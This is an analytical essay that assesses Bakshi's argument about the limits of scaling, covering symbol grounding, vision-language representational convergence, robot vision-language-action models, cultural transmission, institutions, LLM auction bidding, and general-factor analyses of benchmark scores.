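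His opponents can use the small number of words against him. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that Harnad proposed in 1990 to sort sensory input into categories, use these to ground a set of elementary symbols, and build the rest of the language by combining them. Models trained on photographs and captions seem to have begun to do this. Bakshi, who credits Harnad with the point, replies that such a model has only swapped the dictionary for one that pairs Chinese words with images, because it receives the images in a statistical encoding.

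That reply implies that human sight also cuts us off from the world, since the eye converts light into nerve signals. Encoding alone therefore cannot be what cuts a system off. A better objection for Harnad is that a grounded system must be able to recognize and deal with the things its words refer to, as a robot would. Captioning photographs involves recognizing those things but not dealing with them.

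### Can text carry a link to the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that sensory contact is the wrong requirement. They start from a 2020 thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers one castaway in the other's place. It has never seen a coconut, so its signal for "coconut" seems to mean something only to the castaway who reads it. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often answer such questions plausibly.

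In their own thought experiment, implants record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The model's words would have rich links to sights, sounds and movements, but it would still only be predicting records of other people's contact with the world, as a language model does. Linking a word to a stored image also does not explain what makes the image about anything.

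Most philosophical theories of what makes an internal state about something combine two conditions. The state must carry information about the thing, as smoke does about fire, and the system must have come to use the state because it carries that information. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and natural selection favoured them because they do. Unlike smoke, these neurons have a function because of this history, so firing when there is no edge is an error.

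Text carries information about the world because its writers interacted with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that reinforcement learning from human feedback can give a model's internal states the history they need to refer to things. Roughly, if raters reward accurate answers, training preserves some internal states because they track the facts. They conclude that a model trained only on text could refer to things, and that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. They do not claim that such a model understands anything.

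The quality of the link depends on the raters. If they don't check the answers, they may reward whatever sounds right, and training will then preserve states that track plausibility rather than truth. Automatic checks are stricter, but most of them test programs and mathematics rather than claims about physical things such as horses and valves. The theory is also about what a model's states refer to, not how capable the model is, so two models could behave identically even if only one had the history that reference requires. Predicting what a larger model will be able to do requires asking how much of the world's structure it can recover from text.

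### Do text and images lead to the same representation?

A model can recover some of that structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe research in which GPT-3 saw a few colour names paired with their red, green and blue values, then produced good values for other colour names.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. They reason that photographs and captions are both effects of the same events, and that the more tasks a model has to handle, the fewer representations will work for all of them. They describe their argument as roughly in line with the view that scale is enough, although some methods would use scale more efficiently than others.

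The numbers inside a vision model and a language model have no common units, so Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. They took 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions. For each pair they found the 10 images that a vision model places closest to the image, and the 10 captions that a language model places closest to the caption. The score for pair *i* is the share of neighbours that match:

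$$s_i = \frac{|N_{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{10}$$

The alignment of two models is the average of this score over all pairs. It would be 1 if the models always chose the same neighbours, and about 0.01 if they chose at random. Better language models aligned more closely with vision models, but the highest alignment was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this meant strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with much left to explain. They also conceded that models cannot converge on information that only one of them receives. For example, a caption may not convey what a total solar eclipse is like, and an image cannot easily convey a belief in free speech.

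*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that much of the agreement between vision and language models depends on using a small collection of images. Among 1,024 images, a car may have the same neighbours in both models simply because there are few alternatives. Among millions, the vision model might place a car next to others in the same pose, while the language model places its caption next to captions about the same make. When the collection grew to 15 million, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on collections of up to that size.

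Language and vision models share broad categories. Agreement held steady when Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow in proportion to the collection. Longer captions improved agreement, but it levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision models. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, recent language models also aligned less closely with vision than the earlier trend predicted.

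*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) disputes that last finding. The researchers compared 21 language models and found that the trend persists when the captions are informative. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation between alignment and MMLU exam scores was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 when the captions were cut to a tenth of their length. With noisier Wikipedia captions, it was 0.46. The best-aligned pairs of a vision model and a language model scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But this study also used 1,024 pairs and 10 neighbours, so its results do not answer the criticism about fine detail.

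Other evidence concerns how models use their representations. For each word, a model has an internal direction that makes it more likely to produce that word. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that a single rotation roughly maps these directions from language models onto those of vision models. The researchers took a word's direction from a model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to one region of an image inside a vision-language model. The second model then named a different object in that region. Training on text alone had therefore produced something that another model could use to interpret an image. However, the researchers first had to fit the rotation on a set of known words, so the text model had not found the connection to images by itself.

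Text therefore seems to give a model a coarse map of the visible world, but more text may not be the best way to improve that map. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a 109-million-parameter text model, trained with a different objective, that aligned with vision better than language models 660 times its size. On this measure, changing the training method helped more than a large increase in scale.

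### What a body contributes

Bakshi defends the moderate form of the embodiment thesis, which holds that bodies provide cognitive structures that language training cannot. Bakshi does not defend the stronger claim that nothing without a body could be generally intelligent.

Some of the evidence for the moderate form comes from neurology. Antonio Damasio described patients who could still reason logically but made persistently poor decisions after losing the bodily signals that normally accompany a choice. In a 2004 brain imaging study, Olaf Hauk and colleagues found that reading "kick" or "pick" activates areas near those that control the foot or the hand. Critics reply that the activity may follow understanding instead of producing it. In 2016 Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza found that people born without arms or with severely shortened ones recognized and predicted other people's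 hand actions as well as anyone else, although they could never have rehearsed those actions with hands of their own.

People blind from birth provide a similar test for colour. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues reported in 2019 that 20 blind participants largely agreed with sighted people about the shape, size and texture of animals but disagreed about their colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so this result is unexpected if blind people learn about appearance by remembering descriptions. The blind participants seemed to infer an animal's appearance from other knowledge, such as what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

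In a second study, published in 2021, blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow, but they reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more often than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. So people can acquire a working theory of colour without seeing any, and they appear to learn the theory from language more readily than the individual facts.

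These findings count against the idea that each concept needs its own sense or limb. They do not refute the strong thesis, because every participant had a body and most of the usual senses. Nobody can study a person who grew up without any senses. The main weakness of the strong thesis is therefore a lack of supporting evidence rather than evidence against it, and it can be tested only on machines.

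### How a robot turns an instruction into movement

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes a camera image and an instruction and produces motor commands. Developers usually start with a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the web. They then train it on recordings of robots performing tasks, often operated remotely by a person. Each recording pairs the camera images and the task with the robot's movements.

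Suppose the instruction is "put the cup in the sink". The model cuts the camera image into small patches, turns each patch and each piece of the instruction into a list of numbers, and processes them together. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) and the open model OpenVLA (2024) then produce an action the way a language model produces a word. They describe each small movement of the arm with seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. They divide the range of each number into 256 steps and predict a token for the right step. If the hand can move up to 5 centimetres either way, for example, each step is about 0.4 millimetres. The arm moves, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats.

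A few such predictions a second is slow for delicate work. The model π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, instead refines random numbers into a short sequence of smooth movements, at up to 50 commands a second. All three models learned mainly by imitating demonstrations, so they had little chance to discover causes by trying things out.

### Does web training improve robot control?

Bakshi states that "advances in large language models have not produced advances in embodied sensorimotor control". The RT-2 paper reports a fairly direct test, comparing two models with 5 billion parameters, one trained only on robot data and the other first trained on web data. On unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, the first succeeded about 9% of the time and the second 44%. A web-trained version with 55 billion parameters reached 63%. Pretraining and size both improved performance without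 any additional experience with a robot.

Later results suggest that web training helps a robot more with identifying the right object than with handling it. In 2025 Physical Intelligence tested π0.5, a successor to π0, on household tasks in places that were not in its training data. It also trained versions that each left out one source of data. Removing the web data made no significant difference to overall performance on chores such as putting dishes in a sink, but it made the robot noticeably worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object.

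*VLM4VLA* (2026) compared many vision-language models as starting points for robot control in simulation. Starting from a pretrained model consistently beat training from scratch, but a model's general ability poorly predicted the resulting robot's performance. The main bottleneck was in the model's image processing, not its language processing.

Bakshi's statement is therefore wrong as it stands. The architecture of these robots, and much of what they know about objects, came from the same line of research as language models. A narrower version is well supported, namely that a better language model does not automatically make a more skilful robot. (Bakshi's third prediction asks for more than this, since it concerns proportional gains on bodily and other reasoning from a single advance.)

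### Does robot performance grow with data?

In 2024, Fanqi Lin and colleagues studied how robots' performance depends on their training data, using more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 trials on real robots. Performance in new places improved roughly as a power law in the number of different environments and objects in the training data, while extra demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping. Four people could collect enough varied data in one afternoon for robots to succeed about 90% of the time on each of two simple tasks, in new places and with new objects.

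π0.5 showed a similar pattern with longer chores. Its performance in unfamiliar rooms rose as the developers added training locations, and with about 100 locations it roughly matched a version that had also trained in the test rooms. In November 2025 the company Generalist AI reported a power law for a model trained on 270,000 hours of manipulation, which is over 45 years of waking life. That result is a company's account of its own product, and it mostly concerns how well the model predicts movements, not how many jobs a robot finishes.

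Robot control thus seems to improve with more data, but data of this kind hardly existed until developers set out to collect it. By contrast, language models could learn from text that people had already written for other reasons.

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks on which leading models succeed more than 90% of the time. When *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed details such as the camera angle and the robot's starting position, success fell from 95% to below 30%. Many of the models largely ignored the instruction. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), some kept reaching for the usual place after the researchers had replaced the object with something else. Models in these tests had typically trained on a few dozen demonstrations of each task, which encourages memorization, so the results are weaker evidence about robots trained in a hundred homes.

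Long tasks remain hard even with more training. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 household tasks in simulation and provided 10,000 demonstrations. The winning entry, built on π0.5, scored 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks. A change of camera angle alone does not explain a score that low, though systems from later in 2026 may do better.

### Language first, body second

Bakshi anticipates the reply that robots now learn from real movement, and grants that this training signal is genuine. But Bakshi objects to the order in which the robots' models learn, calling it a developmental inversion. Children handle cups before they can talk about them, whereas these models learn "cup", "left of" and "gently" from the web and get a body afterwards.

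The description is mostly accurate, although π0.5 trained on web and robot data together, so the order is not strict. It is less clear why the order should matter. Bakshi's evidence shows how human concepts form, but not that this is the only way they could form, and the blind participants reached much the same understanding of colour in an unusual way. Huh and colleagues mention children who were born blind and later gained their sight. At first the children could not match what they saw to what they had felt, but they quickly learned to, so a sense gained late can evidently connect with concepts that formed without it.

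Of Bakshi's three examples, "gently" is the most convincing. Photographs seldom show how hard someone is pressing, and many robot models have cameras but no sense of touch. A robot might use the word correctly and still crush an egg. The obvious remedy is to add touch sensors and train on their data, which does not require starting again from infancy.

A fair test would compare two robots with the same total training, one that learned to move first and one that learned language first. If the robot that learned to move first handled unfamiliar objects and forces better, the result would support Bakshi's objection. The version of RT-2 without web training does not settle the question, because it had far less experience of any kind than a child has.

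## Does general intelligence depend on culture, institutions and incentives?

A robot with perfect hands would still need to know what is worth making, and people learn most of that from one another. Bakshi places three constraints above embodiment for this reason: cultural transmission, institutional intelligence and incentive compatibility. Discussions of all three tend to mix up some separate questions:

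- Can a system do the reasoning that a practice requires?
- Do people allow it to take part?
- Must a single system contain what a whole society contains?

### What isolated populations lose

Joseph Henrich, the source of Bakshi's idea of a "collective brain", argues that people owe their success less to individual cleverness than to skills that build up over generations. Kayak builders, for example, almost always copy an existing kayak, and improvements last because other builders copy them too.

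Henrich's best-known case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish remains at older Tasmanian sites but hardly any at sites from the last 3,000 years or so. When Europeans arrived, the islanders had far fewer kinds of tools than mainlanders across the strait.

In 2004 Henrich proposed a model of how this could happen. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few do better through luck or insight. On average, the skill of the best person then changes in each generation by

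$$\Delta = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

where α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much copies vary, and N is the number of learners. Harder skills have a larger α. If α is 8 times β, the skill improves in populations of more than about 1,700 and decays in smaller ones. If α is 9 times β, the threshold is about 4,500. A small population can therefore keep its simple skills and lose its difficult ones without anyone becoming less intelligent.

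The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in 2006 that the tools hunter-gatherers make depend mainly on their environment, so the Tasmanians may have had what they needed. People with plenty of seals and shellfish could sensibly give up fishing. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the evidence linking population size to cultural complexity is weak in general.

Read's explanation fits a case from northwest Greenland less well. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older Inuit there, and the survivors stopped making kayaks and bows. They started again in the 1860s, when migrants from Baffin Island showed them how, so the tools had evidently been useful all along. The case supports the idea that a difficult skill depends on a chain of teachers. It doesn't confirm Henrich's formula, because the skills disappeared with the experts who died rather than eroding gradually.

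The same case counts against treating culture as a requirement for general intelligence in an individual. Bakshi's definition requires only that a general intelligence be able to acquire competencies given enough time and information. The Greenlanders had this ability throughout, and they used it as soon as someone gave them the information.

### How a crew finds its position

Edwin Hutchins studied the team that navigated a US Navy ship. Near land, a sailor on each side sighted landmarks through a telescope and read out their bearings. Another sailor kept time and wrote the bearings down, and a plotter drew each one as a line on the chart. The ship was where the lines crossed. The team repeated this every few minutes, and the sailors who took the bearings didn't need to know where the ship was. When the gyrocompass failed one day, the crew had to do extra arithmetic for each bearing, and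 they found a workable way to divide it among themselves before anyone had planned one.

Hutchins showed that a team can do this thinking, but he did not show that a team is necessary. A skilled navigator can work out a position alone, more slowly, and a satellite receiver does it without a crew. The receiver depends on satellites and the organizations that run them, so it arguably has a larger team than the ship did. Every human navigator also depends on other people's charts and instruments, so a fair test would compare one system with one person, or a group of systems with an organization.

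### Rules, and permission to take part

The economist Douglass North described institutions as the rules of the game, and organizations such as firms and courts as among the players. Rules let strangers cooperate: a merchant can safely ship cloth to a buyer she has never met if a court will make him pay. North thought differences in the quality of such rules largely explain why some countries became richer than others. Bakshi thinks current AI systems are tools within institutions and do not help develop the rules.

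Bakshi looks for a more exact standard in Lon Fuller's eight principles for making law. Fuller introduced them through a story about a king called Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways. For instance, Rex decides cases without general rules and later keeps his code secret. Bakshi turns these principles for rulers into abilities that anyone living under the law must have.

The change works reasonably well for some of the principles. A tenant fined under a rule passed in June for something she did in May needs to see what is wrong with the fine, and researchers could easily give language models cases like hers. The change works less well for the principle that officials must enforce the law as written. In the discussion of incentives, Bakshi treats this as a demand that an agent's behaviour match its own commitments, which is a different requirement.

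Institutions can exclude someone for reasons unrelated to ability. Myra Bradwell passed the Illinois bar exam in 1869, but the state refused to admit her because she was a married woman, and the US Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1873. Her exclusion was not evidence about her legal reasoning. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that only a person can be the inventor on a patent application, and it did not need to decide whether the machine in the case could invent. If only rules like these keep a system out of an institution, a legislature could let it in by changing them, and this would not make the system more intelligent.

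Bakshi could answer that people also learn by taking part. A judge whose decisions other courts overturn learns something that reading alone might not have taught her. That is a good reason to give AI systems such experience, and simulations can provide some of it. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a simulation in which language-model agents propose norms, vote on them and choose whom to punish. Whether good norms emerge depends partly on the model's existing biases and the wording of its instructions, so a simulated institution may owe much of its success to what the model had already learned from text about human institutions.

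### An auction in which honesty pays

The incentive constraint is the easiest of the three to state exactly. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values a lamp at 10 and her only rival bids 7. If she bids 10, she wins, pays 7 and gains 3. Any other bid above 7 has the same result, and a bid below 7 gains her nothing. If the rival bids 12, she loses with a bid of 10 and pays nothing. To win, she would have to bid more than 12 and pay 12 for a lamp she values at 10.

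In general, if her value is *v*, her bid is *b* and the rival's bid is *r*, then leaving ties aside:

$$
\text{gain} =
\begin{cases}
v - r & \text{if } b > r\\
0 & \text{if } b < r
\end{cases}
$$

Her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays. She wants to win whenever *r* is less than *v*, and bidding *v* achieves this for every *r*. So bidding 10 is never worse than any other bid, and she doesn't need to guess what her rival will do.

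Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, tested whether language models bid this way. Three bidders running on the same model each received a private value between 0 and 49 and an instruction to maximize expected profit. The researchers also ran first-price auctions, in which the winner pays her own bid. With three bidders, the standard theoretical bid in these auctions is two-thirds of one's value. The table gives the average distance from the theoretical bid, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The researchers estimated the human figures from published summaries of earlier experiments.

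| Bidder | Second-price auction | First-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3% | 27% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 38% |

GPT-5-mini, the only one of these models that reasons at length before answering, bid almost perfectly. In second-price auctions, people mostly bid too much, while GPT-4o and Gemini mostly bid too little, so the models did not simply copy human mistakes.

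Because textbooks explain both auctions, GPT-5-mini may have recalled the answers. It did worse when the item was worth the same to everyone but each bidder had only a rough estimate of its value. The winner of such an auction has probably overestimated the value, so a sensible bidder bids lower to allow for that. GPT-5-mini was off by 30% in the first-price version and 15% in the second-price version. A participant in a real market has to know a good strategy and also carry it out. In another auction format, where the price rose step by step and bidders chose when to drop out, GPT-5-mini stated the best strategy but never completed the procedure, so the researchers recorded no bids from it.

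Shah and colleagues also built a marketplace like eBay to see whether GPT-4o would react to a change in the rules. When the auction had a fixed end, 63% of decisive bids came in the last period, compared with 7% when late bids extended the auction. Human bidders also bid late more often on eBay, which had a fixed end, than on the early Amazon auction site, where late bids extended the auction.

Economists usually apply the term "incentive compatible" to an auction's rules, whereas Bakshi asks for something similar from the participants. An auction can meet the first standard without its participants meeting the second. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), two models bid under the same rules in 30 trials each. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid equalled its true value every time, while a smaller Llama model's did so only once. Yet the outcome was efficient in all 60 trials. Well-designed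 rules can thus produce good results even when participants don't bid exactly as the theory recommends, which is part of the reason for designing them.

None of these experiments tests Bakshi's fourth prediction, that training with incentive-compatible objectives improves coordination, because Shah and colleagues gave the models no special training for auctions. The auction rules were also explicit, whereas a doctor whose patient is hiding how much he drinks first has to notice that the patient has a reason to lie.

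### Do agents learn from their predecessors?

Researchers have begun to test cultural transmission by having one AI agent pass on what it has learned to the next. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. In one of them, an agent has to set two dials to match two lamps and press buttons in the right order before time runs out. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, though a row of five marks shows its progress. Invented names keep it from relying on anything it has read. The weakest of the six models reached the goal in 0.6% of its lives with no help, and in 95.8% when given a note of at most 300 characters that stated the rules.

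Liu then compared a single agent, which played eight lives and remembered them all, with a chain of eight agents, which played one life each. Each agent in the chain passed only a 300-character note to the next. With all six models, the chain learned less than the single agent. After eight generations, it had got about as far as the single agent had after four lives.

Two variations show that most of the knowledge was lost through writing summaries of summaries. When each new agent received the complete record of earlier lives, the chain did as well as the single agent. When each agent received only a short note, but the note's writer could read the complete record, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where the loss had been largest. The common law guards against this kind of loss because judges can read the original decision as well as later accounts of it.

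Human chains may do better. Liu took the design from a 2021 experiment by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, in which eight people took turns playing an unfamiliar video game, each with two lives, and left messages for the next player. They improved nearly as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. *Language and Experience* (2025) reports a similar experiment with artificial agents, across ten games and ten generations. The agents gradually built up knowledge, but in two of the games later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones, partly because a message describing one good strategy could steer readers away from another.

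Liu's single agent suggests a more basic difference between people and machines. People need to pass on knowledge partly because they forget and die. A system that can keep a complete record, or copy it to a successor, has less need for teachers. Storage could then do for a machine some of what culture does for people.

However, storage alone doesn't keep errors out. Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, formed a group of four small models with 1 to 4 billion parameters each. The models solved problems, mostly in mathematics, and a solution entered a shared memory only if every other model approved it. The models then trained on that memory. Their average scores across four benchmarks rose by 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points. The best method for training a model alone gained 2.9 to 6.5 points less, so three of the four models could have made more than half of their improvement without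 a group.

Peer checking mattered most. The complete system averaged 54.8%. Without peer checking, sharing knowledge lowered the models' average to 37.8%, from roughly 41% before they had learned anything from one another. Zhuang chose mathematics because its answers are clearly right or wrong. Checking would be much harder for a group that shared legal opinions or medical advice.

Culture also lets people use things they could not have invented. *GlossoGen* (2026) reports something similar in groups of language-model agents that developed new languages. Some newcomers learned a language even though they could not have constructed one themselves. It concludes that current models already have the foundations for cumulative culture. This seems fair for a single step of transmission, but human culture has developed over thousands of generations.

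Whether a group of agents becomes more cooperative depends on the model. According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a game about giving resources to one another for ten generations. After each generation, the more successful half survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation grew among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, grew unreliably with Gemini 1.5, and declined with GPT-4o. These are 2024 models, and the design could not rule out that each model drifted toward strategies it already tended to use.

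### Several voices in one model

If debate improves thinking, a system might be able to debate with itself instead of with other systems. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, examined how models reasoned about 8,262 problems. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, often asked itself questions, changed perspective and disagreed with its earlier steps. The share of attempts in which it answered its own questions was about 35 percentage points higher than for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without that training, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

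In a smaller version of R1, they also found a pattern of activity associated with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". They then gave the model number puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. (One answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) Strengthening the pattern raised the model's accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

The change also made the model check its steps and backtrack more often, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from debate. The voices are also only loosely a "society". They share the same parameters and training, so none of them has private information or a reason to mislead the others, and those are the problems that incentive compatibility addresses.

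The training experiment matters more for Bakshi's argument. When the researchers rewarded small models for correct answers and formatting, the models began to question themselves and shift perspective, although the researchers did not reward dialogue. Structured disagreement is one of Bakshi's twenty-three constraints, and general training seems to have produced a simple, internal form of it without anyone working on it separately.

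### A library or a participant?

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to print, libraries and markets, which let people use what others know, and argues that it is a mistake to regard the models primarily as intelligent agents. A market price condenses many facts about supply and demand into one number. A large model similarly condenses a huge body of human writing into something people can search and rearrange. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants.

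Farrell and colleagues say that intelligent agents explore the world, revise their beliefs about it and form new goals, that large models do not, and that scaling "won't change this". They support the claim about scaling mainly by pointing out that models invent facts because they have no conception of truth. They don't say that machines can never be intelligent agents.

The comparison explains much about where models get their abilities, but it doesn't show what they will be unable to do. A court clerk gives people access to knowledge that others produced, and is still an agent. Liu's experiment bears on the question more directly, because agents that remembered their earlier lives worked out rules that weren't in any library. This is a small example of exploring a world and revising beliefs about it, but not of forming new goals, because the designer had fixed the goal in advance.

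Others expect general intelligence to come from groups of agents. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) points out that competition, alliances and social relationships have kept people producing new knowledge, and suggests that people and AI systems may already be starting a similar process on the internet. The two views overlap, since Farrell and colleagues also suggest letting different models debate one another. James Evans co-wrote both their article and the study of inner debate by Kim and colleagues.

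If general intelligence does need a group, developers may still be able to reach it by scaling, since running a thousand agents together is one way to spend more compute when a model is in use. A thousand copies of one model might add little, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. Zhuang's mixed group improved faster than groups of similar models and levelled off at a higher score. But a developer can train several different models and could sell the whole group as a single system.

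### Proofs that others build on

Mathematics is a good place to look for an AI system that takes part in culture, because contributing to it takes little permission. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, unlike that of a legal judgment, which only an appointed judge can give.

In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two 5-by-5 tables of numbers, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, with 96 multiplications. The previous record, set by people, was 98. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer published a method that needs 95.

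*TerraLingua* (2026) describes what cumulative culture needs, including records that outlive their creators and accurate transmission from one generation to the next. A published algorithm or proof provides both. Bakshi also requires that a participant inherit, reinterpret and extend earlier knowledge. AlphaTensor extended earlier knowledge but inherited little of it, because it learned mostly by trial and error. A language model that reads the literature and proves something new from it would do all three.

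Such a model does not stay to answer questions or see what others make of its work, but that alone does not exclude it from taking part in mathematics. Évariste Galois clearly took part, though he died in 1832, years before other mathematicians took up his ideas. A better objection to counting the model as a participant is that Galois chose his own problems. If people pick every problem and decide which results matter, the model's role is closer to that of a telescope, which has also contributed a great deal to science. Bakshi wrote that no deployed system participated in cultural transmission as of early 2026. Once mathematicians build on a deployed model's proofs, that claim can be true of mathematics only if participation includes choosing problems and responding to critics, and researchers can test whether a system does either.

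## Do gains in one ability carry over to others?

Experiments can test whether progress on one constraint brings progress on the rest. Bakshi expects little transfer, meaning that training or progress aimed at one ability will do little to improve another. In the preprint, he makes five predictions and specifies a result that would refute each.

| | Prediction | Result that would refute it | Status |
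|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Progress on symbol grounding will not transfer to causal reasoning | Scores on the two correlate above 0.7 across at least ten frontier model families in the same twelve months | Untested |
| 2 | Cultural transmission and institutional intelligence will vary together much more closely than either does with causal reasoning | Cultural transmission correlates as strongly with causal reasoning as with institutional intelligence, within a 95% confidence interval, across at least ten model comparisons | Untested |
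| 3 | No single architectural advance will bring proportional gains on bodily and non-bodily tasks within one model generation | One release gains on both, within a factor of two, with the same weights and no task-specific training | Untested |
| 4 | Training with incentive-compatible objectives will improve coordination among agents | A comparable model with ordinary training does as well or better over at least five evaluations | Untested |
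| 5 | No single architectural innovation will bring gains on several constraints | One innovation brings significant gains on at least three constraints at two or more levels, against at least three earlier models, and two independent groups review the comparison | Untested, but doubtful |

No published study appears to have run any of these tests as Bakshi describes them, so none of the predictions has been confirmed or refuted yet. But a good deal of evidence bears on the underlying question, and some of it suggests what the results would be.

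Even if Prediction 4 came true, we would learn little about transfer, because the prediction concerns whether training aimed at one ability improves that same ability. Most defenders of scaling would expect that improvement.

### One factor behind many scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarize this pattern with a general factor, a single score for each person that accounts for as much of the variation across the tests as possible. In people it typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation. Several researchers have since run the same kind of analysis on language models.

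*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) uses public results for 591 models. Every pair of tests correlated positively, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) studies models that had only been pretrained. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses fewer models but follows them over time.

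| | Models | Tests | Variation the first factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Ruan and colleagues also found that within a family of models, such as the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the score on the general factor rose by about the same amount each time training compute grew tenfold. Families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into ability. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, the researchers could predict fairly precisely how well GPT-4 would do as an agent on multi-step tasks.

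Epoch AI found a similar pattern in its own collection of results. The median correlation between two tests was 0.79 when they belonged to the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 when they belonged to different ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large factor and a second that is barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on the second factor, named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, tend to be good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and mathematics.

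### Shared ability or shared growth?

Among children aged six to sixteen, running speed correlates with vocabulary because both improve with age, but this is no reason to expect sprint training to teach a child new words. Scores on different tasks could correlate across AI models for a similar reason, since newer models usually have more parameters, more data and better training, which help with nearly everything. Epoch AI itself warns that including models released years apart raises the correlations, because such models differ on almost any task.

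The size of this effect is easy to estimate. If two tests have nothing in common except that scores on both rise with release date, the correlation between them is

$$r_{AB} = r_{A,\text{date}} \times r_{B,\text{date}}$$

where each term on the right is a test's correlation with release date. In Krakauer's data, date explained 47% of the variation on a school arithmetic test and 72% on a test of graduate-level science. The correlations are the square roots of these shares, about 0.69 and 0.85, so date alone would produce a correlation of about 0.58 between the two tests.

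When Krakauer removed the time trend from every test, the first factor still explained 77% of the remaining variation, so release date is not the whole explanation. But models released in the same month can differ greatly in scale. They also learn from much of the same text, and their developers aim at the same benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general score and its number of parameters. That leaves most of the variation unexplained, but parameter count measures only part of scale because it leaves out the amount of training data.

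The tests also overlap. Ilić and Gignac took nine of their twelve from MMLU, a single collection of multiple-choice exams. They suggest this narrow range may have inflated the general factor, which they prefer to call general "ability" or "achievement" rather than intelligence. None of the three studies in the table tested robot control, work inside an institution or anything else from the upper half of Bakshi's ladder.

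The scaling hypothesis, however, hardly depends on whether the abilities help one another, since one model can train on every subject. The general factor is good evidence that scale improves many text-based abilities together, as the hypothesis predicts, but it is poor evidence that gains in one ability carry over to others.

Krakauer argues that this unity is now breaking up as models specialize. On four tests, the first factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onward. Krakauer says the last group is too small to settle the matter. The evidence may be even weaker than that, because if four models had purely random scores on four tests, the first factor would typically explain around 60% of the variation.

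Krakauer also reports that once the general factor is removed, the remaining correlations are mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. This is expected whether or not models specialize. The factor was close to a plain average of the five tests, and what is left after subtracting an average must roughly cancel out, so the five remainders have an average correlation of about −0.25. The pattern among particular tests is more interesting, because competition mathematics was positively correlated with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming. But the first of these correlations fell from 0.92 to 0.13 between one group of eight models and the next group of seven.

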